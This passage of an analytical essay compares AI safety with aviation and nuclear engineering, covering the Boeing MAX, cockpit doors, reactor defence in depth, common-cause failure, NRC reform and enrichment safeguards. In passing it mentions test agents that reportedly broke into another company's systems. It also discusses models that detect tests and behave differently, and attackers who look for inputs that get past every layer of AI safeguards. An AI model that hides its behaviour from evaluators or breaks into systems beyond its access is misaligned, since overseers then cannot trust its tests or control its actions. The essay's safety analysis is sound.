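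Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how this arrangement worked for the MAX. They found that in 2016 one of these employees raised concerns within Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of a faulty sensor, both of which were central to the crashes. The employee did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

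Boeing also had evidence against its assumption about pilots. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing did not disclose this result, and the rules did not require it to. Boeing also did not tell airline pilots that MCAS existed.

Staff from one party wrote the committee's report, and its language is harsh. But the NTSB made the same basic criticism of the assumptions about pilots, and the test pilot's result comes from a Boeing document.

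Besides delegation, the committee staff faulted FAA managers for sometimes overruling the agency's own specialists at Boeing's request. The FAA's former legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate its safety does not seem to explain this deference, since Congress had removed the duty to promote before the agency certified the MAX. Congress did so in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people, much as it had separated the nuclear regulator from the promotion of nuclear power two decades earlier. Flying had also become much safer while the FAA still had a duty to promote it.

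### Learning from near misses

The fault in the Lion Air aircraft had appeared the day before the crash. A different crew was flying it to Jakarta when MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely. The captain reported the warning messages but not the stabiliser's movements or the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn how the problem had been solved.

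The airline industry had learned long before how dangerous such silence could be. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

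Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish them. Its staff remove names before sharing a report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Engineers call this no-blame reporting, although it offers only limited protection from punishment for honest mistakes.

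Accident investigation is also separate from regulation. The NTSB told a Senate committee that it does not write operating standards or certify aircraft, and that it tries to improve safety through recommendations. It therefore has no certification decisions to defend when an aircraft crashes. In the MAX case it made seven recommendations to the FAA, several of them about the FAA's own guidance, but the FAA can decline to follow them. Investigations can also be slow, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* mentions the airlines' concern that delays are holding back improvements.

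Aviation's long-run safety record is very good. IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, says in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026) that there was one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. If flights average two hours, the later figure is about one per 11 million flight hours. This is roughly a tenth of the rate in the British estimate of one severe accident per million hours in the 1960s, although the definitions may not match exactly.

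Single years are less informative. IATA counted 51 accidents of all kinds in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, down from 1.42 in 2024, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Most of those deaths came from two disasters, an Air India crash that killed 241 people on board and a collision over Washington that killed 67, according to Atlas Magazine's *IATA* (2026). Fatal accidents rose from seven to eight, which is well within what chance would produce. These totals also can't show how much of the long-run improvement came from incident reporting, since engines, navigation and pilot training all improved over the same decades.

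### Hijackers and cockpit doors

Certification analysis covers accidents. In its guide, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider outside events such as lightning, ice and bird strikes, but its definition of an external event excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". The exclusion makes sense because engineers who multiply two small probabilities assume that the failures are unrelated, and an attacker can make them happen together.

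On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers seized four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Backup systems and one-in-a-billion calculations did not help, because the aircraft were working properly. An airliner responds to its controls the same way whether the person at them wants to land it or fly it into a building. In the terms of the first section, the good and bad uses share the same fuel, engines and flying, and they separate at the cockpit door, which determines who can reach the controls.

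Cockpit doors were flimsy before 2001. In January 2002 the FAA issued a rule requiring doors that could withstand force and small-arms fire, and airlines had until April 2003 to install them. The new doors also had to meet ordinary safety requirements. For instance, they had to let air through if the cockpit suddenly lost pressure, because a sealed door could leave a dangerous pressure difference between the cockpit and the cabin.

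No hijacker has repeated the September 11 attacks. The doors are probably much of the reason, because knives like the hijackers' are of little use against them. But airports also improved their screening, and passengers became much more willing to fight back. Passengers on the fourth aircraft fought back that same morning, once they had heard about the others.

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. Airline staff could enter with an emergency code if the pilots were unconscious, but a switch in the cockpit could override the code, in case a hijacker forced someone to reveal it. The captain tried and failed to break down the door. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps and all 150 people on board died. In 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked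 out his co-pilot in the same way and crashed the plane, killing 33 people.

A stronger door would not have helped, and weakening it would have made it easier for hijackers to break in. If the captain always has a way to get in, a hijacker can use it too by threatening the captain. After the crash, many airlines required two people to be in the cockpit at all times but left the door unchanged. European regulators later let airlines decide whether to require this after assessing the risk.

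AI developers face a similar choice over who can override a model's restrictions. If trusted staff can do so in an emergency, anyone who steals their passwords can too. If nobody can, the developer may be unable to correct the model when it goes wrong.

### Will AI become safe as jet engines did?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, expects AI to become safe much as jet aircraft did. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time as Meta's chief AI scientist, he objects to the idea that developers will switch on a superintelligent system and immediately lose control of it. He compares that scenario to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people on board without testing it. Airliners became safe, he says, through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering".

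LeCun also thinks it is too early to solve the problem, because nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing worry about it now to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He thinks mistakes along the way may hurt some people, as they did with cars and planes, but will not wipe out humanity.

LeCun has not changed his mind since. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his views on recent incidents of rogue AI. In Seoul that October, he argued that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He expects gradual progress in many fields, so he thinks no all-powerful AI can suddenly appear.

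Much of this fits the history of aviation. Engineers did not know in advance how to make an airliner safe, and they learned much of what they now know from accidents. In a note added to the interview, TIME's editors wrote that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. The process could continue because each crash destroyed one aircraft and left the rest of the industry intact. Investigators could recover the flight recorders, and regulators could ground every aircraft of the same type, as the FAA did three days after the second MAX crash.

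Many AI failures are of this kind. If an agent deletes a customer's database, its developer can find out why and fix the fault. LeCun's argument works only if people can do this after every serious AI failure. He expects that they can, mainly because he thinks progress will be gradual. But gradual progress helps only if failures in weaker systems reveal the problems that stronger ones will have.

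Refinement also depends on tests that show how the product will behave in use. Unlike a jet engine, some AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. For such a model, dividing 3 by the hours observed bounds only its failure rate when it detects a test. More hours of the same testing would not reveal its failure rate in use, so this is a difference in kind by the definition in the first section.

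Volkswagen did make engines that behaved differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

LeCun answers fears of a hostile AI by arguing that the desire to dominate comes from the evolution of social species, not from intelligence. He may be right, but a system can behave differently under test without any such desire. Volkswagen's software did so because its programmers wrote it that way, and a model could learn to do so in training if that earned better scores.

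LeCun also proposes building AI systems with fixed objectives, so that they cannot produce an output that breaks their guardrails. If developers managed this, the comparison with engines would be much stronger, but they would still have to write the guardrails. He considers this manageable and compares it to writing laws for people. However, people look for loopholes in laws, which is why countries also need police and courts.

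Unlike the parts of an aircraft, a pilot can hide his condition from an examiner. The Germanwings co-pilot had concealed a psychiatric illness from his employer. Airlines had tested his flying skill thoroughly, but more simulator sessions would not have revealed what he intended. Information from outside the tests, such as a warning from the doctors who had judged him unfit to work, might have helped.

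Researchers exposed Volkswagen in a similar way, by fitting measuring equipment to its cars and driving them on ordinary roads. AI developers can likewise monitor a model in normal use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Such monitoring can reveal a fault that the tests missed, but only once the model is in a position to do harm.

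## Nuclear reactors: systems whose only job is safety

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat for days and melts unless it is cooled. Much of a nuclear plant is therefore equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong. People who say that nuclear safety measures serve only safety usually have this equipment in mind.

### How a reactor can fail

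When a uranium atom splits, it releases heat and two or three neutrons, which can split other atoms. The power stays steady when, on average, exactly one neutron from each split causes another split. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators can insert some of the rods to lower the power or all of them to stop the chain reaction. Water carries the heat away to make steam for the turbine.

If each atom that splits causes more than one other to split, the power rises. In a runaway reaction it rises faster than the water can remove the heat. A reactor can also overheat after a normal shutdown, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat. This decay heat starts at 6 or 7 per cent of full power and is still about half a per cent a day later. In a large reactor producing about 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than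 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel melts, and any radioactive material that escapes into the air endangers people outside the plant.

In light-water reactors, the most common type, the water that cools the core and makes the steam is also one of the strongest protections against a runaway reaction. The water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium much more readily, so if the water boils away, the chain reaction dies out.

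### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several successive layers of protection so that no single failure causes a disaster. The AI Now Institute credits a 1973 American government report with introducing this idea and the concept of a design-basis accident, which a plant must withstand without harm to people or the environment.

The usual example of a design-basis accident is a break in a large cooling pipe. Designers first try to prevent the break with good steel and regular inspections. If the pipe breaks anyway, instruments detect the falling pressure and the control rods drop in. Emergency pumps then inject water, and diesel generators run the pumps if the grid has failed. If the fuel still melts, the containment building should hold in most of the radioactive material. If the containment leaks, the authorities can evacuate people living nearby.

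Some of these measures have no role in generating electricity, while others do:

| Measure | Role in an accident | Role in ordinary production |
|---|---|---|
| Metal tubes around the fuel | Hold in radioactive material | Hold the fuel in place and keep the water clean |
| Pressure vessel and pipes | Keep water around the fuel | Carry hot water under pressure |
| Control rods | Stop the chain reaction | Start the reactor and adjust its power |
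| Operator training | Helps the crew find the fault | Fewer unplanned shutdowns |
| Emergency cooling | Replaces lost water | None |
| Backup generators | Run the pumps if the grid fails | None |
| Containment building | Holds in radioactive material | None |
| Evacuation plans | Move people out of danger | None |

So the claim that nuclear safety equipment serves only safety is true of about half the list. Even within that half, owners have more reason to buy some systems than others. Emergency cooling protects the reactor, which is worth billions of dollars, so a prudent owner might buy some of it without being required to. A containment building does little for a reactor that has already melted and mainly protects other people, so somebody usually has to require it.

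Emergency equipment, unlike train brakes, isn't tested by daily use, so a pump can be broken for months before anyone notices. Suppose a pump develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average. If staff test it every month, a fault stays hidden for about half a month on average, and the pump will fail about once in every 240 times it is needed. If they test it once a year, it will fail about once in 20. Single-purpose equipment therefore depends partly on frequent testing, though staff can also leave equipment switched off by mistake after a test.

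### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

Until the 1970s, engineers designed plants to withstand a list of accidents without calculating how likely each one was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) introduced such calculations, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with an event that could lead to an accident, list the systems that must then work, and multiply their probabilities of failure.

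Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators all fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and workers fail to restore power in time one time in five. This sequence of failures would damage the core once in 50,000 years. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can think of to get a total for the plant. Then they estimate how often radioactive material would escape from the containment, and how many people it would make ill or kill.

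The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It was poorly received, partly because of its origins. The NRC's short history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), traces it to officials of the previous regulator, who also promoted nuclear power and wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. According to the AI Now Institute, critics also objected that the equipment data were uncertain and that the analysts had overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. In January 1979 the NRC disavowed the study's executive summary.

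Today the NRC's usual benchmark is that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. With just over 90 American reactors, that would allow about one core-damage accident a century. Experience can't confirm that rate, because it would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident by the rule in the section on aircraft, where the upper bound on the accident rate is 3 divided by the time observed. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and three major accidents have destroyed the cores of five of them. One accident in about 7,000 reactor-years is somewhat worse than the American benchmark, but three is a small number and two of the accidents happened in countries with different regulators.

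### Three Mile Island

The first of the three accidents happened in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC had disavowed the summary. At four in the morning, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor. Backup pumps started, but two closed valves blocked their water. Someone had left the valves closed after a test two days earlier. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, then stuck open.

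A lamp in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. It had stayed open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water towards one gauge, which showed the water level rising. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling, so they cut back the emergency flow, and about half the core melted.

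A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant of the same make in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wanted to warn other customers, but no warning had reached Three Mile Island. Within a year of the accident, the industry founded a body called INPO, partly to pass on such lessons.

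The containment held, and people nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives. One device built only for safety therefore protected the public after operators had throttled another. The operators had lacked a clear display and the right training, which a plant also needs for ordinary production. People who supervise AI agents can make the mistake the crew made with the lamp if an agent's log records only the commands it sent, not whether they worked.

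Three Mile Island also restored the credibility of risk assessment. The AI Now Institute notes that the Reactor Safety Study had rated this type of accident as one of the most probable. The study had also pointed to key weaknesses behind the accident, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. But the accident showed that analysts estimating a plant's risk had to consider the people who ran it as well as its hardware.

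### When one cause defeats every layer

Common-cause failure, which aircraft designers also look for, is dangerous because a single cause can disable several layers of protection. Suppose a plant has three layers, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million demands, but a common cause can make that more frequent.

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause strikes once in 1,000 demands, so all three layers fail together about once in 1,000 demands, a thousand times as often as the first calculation suggested. In general, if *n* layers each fail with probability *p* and a fraction *β* of the failures are shared, the probability that all of them fail is

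*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ.

With these numbers, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than 0.000001. A fourth layer exposed to the same cause would shrink only the second term, so it would make almost no difference. Reducing the shared fraction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would make joint failure about ten times rarer.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study has an appendix on such failures, and Rausand and Haugen (2020), in *History of Risk Assessment*, trace models of them to the same year. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some foam while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency cooling of one reactor. The operators used pumps from the ordinary water system to keep the fuel covered, so production equipment served as the backup for safety equipment.

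At Fukushima in Japan, the shared cause was a flood. When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the three reactors in operation shut down as designed. The plant lost its connection to the grid, and its diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high swept over a site its owner had prepared for waves of less than 6 metres. Water flooded generators and electrical panels, many of them in basements, and left only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators working. Three cores melted over the next few days, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew up several buildings.

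If each generator had failed independently once in every 100 times it was needed, the chance of losing 12 of them would have been about one in a trillion trillion. The real chance was close to the chance of a large enough wave. In 2008 the owner's engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company did not build higher defences. The surviving generator was cooled by air instead of seawater, and the flood did not reach its electrical panels. It supplied power to two other reactors that were already shut down for inspection, and their fuel was unharmed.

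After Fukushima, the American nuclear industry adopted a strategy called FLEX, which the NRC describes as additional resources for supplying power and water. Companies store portable pumps and generators away from the reactor, so an event that disables the fixed equipment is less likely to destroy the spares.

AI developers also use several layers of protection. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and have a second model check the answers. If the second model is a version of the first, an input that defeats one may well defeat the other. Attackers, unlike natural hazards such as tsunamis, also search for inputs that get past every layer. The same arithmetic applies, but the fraction of failures that the layers share could be large, and an estimate of it made before attackers begin searching will probably be too low.

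### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine was of a type derived from reactors that made plutonium for bombs. Like them, it used blocks of graphite to slow the neutrons and water only to cool the fuel. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so when it boiled away in this type of reactor, fewer neutrons were lost. The graphite kept slowing them, and the power could rise.

On the night of 25 April 1986, the staff at Chernobyl were testing a safety function. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need about a minute to take over the cooling pumps, and the engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could drive the pumps in the meantime as it slowed down. They switched off the emergency cooling for the test. The reactor's power fell much lower than planned, and they pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it again.

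Early on 26 April, after the test had begun, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods began to move into the core, each with a length of graphite attached below it. In normal operation the graphite kept water, which absorbs neutrons, out of the rod's channel. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the power there jumped. Within seconds the reaction ran out of control and explosions tore the reactor open. The reactor had no Western-style containment building. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer.

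Engineers had noticed this effect of the rods three years earlier, at a plant in Lithuania, but nobody had corrected it or properly explained it to Chernobyl's operators. The rods are an extreme example of what can go wrong when a device serves both safety and production. Train brakes did both jobs well, but a part of these rods that was useful in normal running made an emergency shutdown dangerous. A device that does both jobs needs testing in the conditions where they might conflict.

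Safety tests can also cause accidents, as one did at Chernobyl. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were being tested too.

The military origins of the design help to explain the accident, so civilian and military nuclear technology were not fully separate in this case. But as on the railways, engineers could improve safety without separating the two. They added neutron absorbers to the remaining reactors, changed the fuel, and altered the control rods so that they worked faster and no longer raised the power. Several reactors of this type still generate electricity in Russia.

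### A regulator with two aims

The claim about "only safety" can also apply to institutions, and the American nuclear regulator is a good test of it. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, with weapons as its first priority. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, and the AEC then had to both promote and regulate the industry. Critics thought one agency could not do both honestly. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed a law that broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a separate agency took over research and development.

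The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but its safety record was better than that conflict of interest might suggest. It required containment buildings and emergency cooling, and it produced the 1973 report on defence in depth. So a regulator that also promotes an industry can still require equipment whose only purpose is safety. But the AEC's dual role reduced public trust in it, which was part of the problem with the Reactor Safety Study.

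For the next fifty years the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power. Its mission was to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety" (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*). In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which Congress had passed with support from both parties. The Act requires the NRC to license and regulate efficiently, and not to "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC accordingly adopted a new mission statement in January 2025, under which it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025).

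President Trump went further in an executive order of 23 May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Under the order, the NRC's mission includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The NRC must consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power in licensing decisions, and must decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months. The order also sets a national goal of expanding nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

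The NRC still does not build or fund reactors, so it has not become the AEC again. But since 2024, safety has no longer been its only concern, and it was never the AEC's only concern. The claim that nuclear power has an institution concerned only with safety describes one American agency for about half a century.

### The new rules

The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish revising its regulations. In March the agency said it would meet the deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue well into 2027, as Murphy reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026).

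The main reactor rules that the NRC completed under the order in the autumn of 2026 concern procedure:

- Applicants can support a licence application with test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has demonstrated. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) adds that they must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety.
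- Hearings on contested applications, which often took years, should now take about a year, or six months in the simplest cases. They can start before NRC staff finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
- The NRC's independent committee of safety experts will concentrate on new designs and the most safety-significant issues, under a rule announced in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

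None of these rules allows a weaker containment. But independent reviews are also layers of protection, and they too can fail from a common cause. If the Department of Energy misjudges a design and the NRC relies on its analysis, the same mistake gets past both agencies. The order told the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments had already addressed. The final rule is more cautious, because the NRC says it will still evaluate safety independently.

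A separate set of licensing rules, finished in March 2026, gives risk assessment a larger role by letting designers of any type of reactor use it to determine the reactor's safety requirements (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). This allows for designs that the old rules were not written for, but it also makes safety depend more on whether analysts have thought of every shared cause of failure.

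The largest changes were still proposals when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance updated its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) on 1 September. One is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly the most consequential in a generation. Another would drop the principle that plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC planned to finalize both in February 2027.

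The NRC's political independence is also disputed. Since February 2025 the agency has had to submit its rules to a White House office, which reviews the significant ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said the president's orders had compromised that independence. Nieh rejected this and told Murphy that the agency would not issue a decision "if it's not safe", even if it needed more than 18 months.

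### Demand from AI, and the cost of caution

In its November 2025 report, the AI Now Institute argues that demand from the AI industry is driving these changes. AI companies want five to fifty gigawatts more power by 2028, while the largest reactors supply about one gigawatt each. The order names AI as one of the industries that nuclear energy could power. A companion order directs the Department of Energy to designate AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities. The institute objects that the government is relaxing safety standards for AI without showing that the public benefit justifies the risk. It also says that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that would supply them, which may create conflicts of interest.

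The evidence shows that AI is one of the causes, but probably not the only one. Supporters of the ADVANCE Act also wanted nuclear power for climate and energy security, and the order contains a long complaint about decades of slow licensing, which is much older than the AI boom. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

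The institute's most detailed objection concerns radiation. Regulators assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is free of risk (the linear no-threshold model). On the usual estimate, 1,000 millisieverts adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, so under this model 10 millisieverts adds about 0.05 points. ALARA follows from the model, because even a dose below the legal limit is worth reducing if it is cheap to do so.

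Trump says in the order that the linear model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads to rules against radiation below natural levels. The direct evidence of harm is weak below about 100 millisieverts, but that does not show that such doses are harmless, and the institute points out that the main international bodies have weighed the alternatives and kept the model. The NRC's proposal is narrower than the order's language. McDermott reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) that it would keep the present dose limits and require stricter measures as exposure approaches them. It is unclear how far doses would rise within those limits if ALARA were dropped, but dropping it would not in itself make a meltdown more likely.

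Defenders of the changes reply that caution also causes deaths. The order says that minimising trivial risks ignores the pollution from other sources of energy. After Germany began closing its reactors in 2011, coal plants replaced much of their output, and economists estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Official counts also attribute more than 2,000 deaths, many of them among elderly people, to the strain of evacuation and displacement after the Fukushima accident, and only one to radiation.

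The German deaths, however, followed from a decision to close working plants, not from strict licensing of new ones. A strict rule causes deaths in this way only if it stops a plant that someone would otherwise have built and something dirtier takes its place. A reactor that replaces a coal plant saves many more lives than one that replaces a gas plant or a solar farm. A reactor that supplies a data centre nobody would otherwise have built may replace no other power source, in which case its benefit depends on what the data centre is for.

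The argument also applies to AI regulation, because people could die if a useful medical system is delayed. To weigh such a delay, a regulator needs to estimate how much risk the extra caution removes. The NRC can do this roughly for many reactor rules using probabilistic risk assessment, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a general-purpose AI model.

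## Nuclear fuel: separating electricity from weapons

Containment buildings and emergency pumps protect people from reactor accidents, but they don't stop a government from using its nuclear industry to make a bomb. Safeguards are meant to do that, and they work only if outsiders can tell civilian uses of nuclear material from military ones. Klyman and Piliero think "hard lines" make this possible. Such lines exist, but they come later in the process of making a bomb than the phrase suggests, and governments have had to work to maintain them.

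### Enrichment and reprocessing

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the processes that produce them also have a place in the nuclear power industry.

Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two forms are chemically identical but differ in mass by about one per cent, so enrichment plants separate them by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers prefer more than 90 per cent.

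Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant can separate it from the intensely radioactive waste in the spent fuel. The separated plutonium can then go into reactors or weapons, as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*.

So Klyman and Piliero go too far when they write that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose. France separates plutonium from spent fuel and mixes it with uranium to make new reactor fuel. Enrichment to low levels is even more clearly a civilian activity. Most of the roughly 500 commercial reactors operating or under construction need enriched fuel, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Even bomb-grade uranium powers American submarines and some research reactors.

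A weaker version of their claim is true, because a country that can buy fuel needs neither kind of plant. Four companies (Rosatom, Urenco, CNNC and Orano) had more than 99 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity in 2022. So other governments have reason to ask why a country with a single power reactor is building its own enrichment plant.

### How much work is left at reactor grade

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. The number of units per kilogram depends on the concentration of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the leftover uranium, called tails. It does not depend on the type of machine.

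Holdren uses this measure to calculate how much of the work of making bomb material goes into making ordinary reactor fuel. Starting from natural uranium and assuming tails of 0.3 per cent, a kilogram of fuel enriched to 5 per cent takes 7.29 units of work. A kilogram of bomb material enriched to 93 per cent takes 19.7 kilograms of that fuel and another 58 units. Making that much fuel takes about 144 units, so 71 per cent of the total work goes into reaching reactor grade.

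For fuel at 4.5 per cent and a final product at 90 per cent, the same assumptions give 69 per cent, so "about 70 per cent" is a fair summary. The standard formula gives these shares:

| Uranium-235 | Example of use | Share of the work needed to reach 90 per cent |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium, which some heavy-water reactors burn | 0% |
| 4.5% | Fuel for ordinary power reactors | 69% |
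| 20% | Upper limit for some advanced reactor designs | 90% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because that is when most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4.5 per cent uranium-235, only about 21 of those 140 are left. The amount of material to process also shrinks. A tonne of natural uranium becomes 120 to 130 kilograms of reactor fuel, or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material, according to the World Nuclear Association.

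The 5 per cent limit is clear because inspectors can easily measure whether uranium has been enriched past it. But uranium at that level needs relatively little further enrichment to be usable in a bomb, which the association says is why enrichment plants are under such tight international supervision. Fuel for reactors that need uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent would require even less.

The size of the power industry adds to the difficulty. By Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that supply one large reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 simple bombs a year.

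### The treaty and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is a bargain between countries that have nuclear weapons and countries that don't. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others acquire one and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and entitles them to a share in the technology.

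The treaty forbids nuclear explosives, but it does not ban enrichment or reprocessing. A member can lawfully do most of the work of making bomb material if it declares the plant and lets inspectors in. The treaty also allows some military uses. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms describes how a member can remove material from inspection to fuel a submarine, after making an arrangement with the agency.

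Inspectors check a country's nuclear material much as auditors check a bank's money. They start with a plant's opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there now. They also take samples, seal containers, install cameras and look for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

How closely inspectors need to look depends on the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. A year's fuel for a large reactor contains about 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 13 significant quantities.

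Inspectors try to detect the loss of one significant quantity before anyone could turn it into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a country would need 7 to 10 days to convert plutonium metal into bomb components, and 3 to 12 months to convert low-enriched uranium. Plants whose material could be converted faster therefore need more frequent checks.

Accounting has limits at plants that handle large amounts of material in bulk. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within half a per cent. The possible error is 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities. Enough plutonium for several bombs could be missing without the accounts showing it, which is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

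The thresholds also reflect what governments will pay for. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, so any change to the figure is politically charged.

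Unlike a reactor core, a government that wants a bomb can adapt to safeguards, and the IAEA plans for this. Its glossary describes how a state might replace missing fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors have left. Undeclared plants are the hardest problem. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared work as well as check declared material.

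### India's test in 1974

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes only, but no international inspectors checked that it did. India built its own reprocessing plant and separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. It used that plutonium in a nuclear device, which it exploded under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

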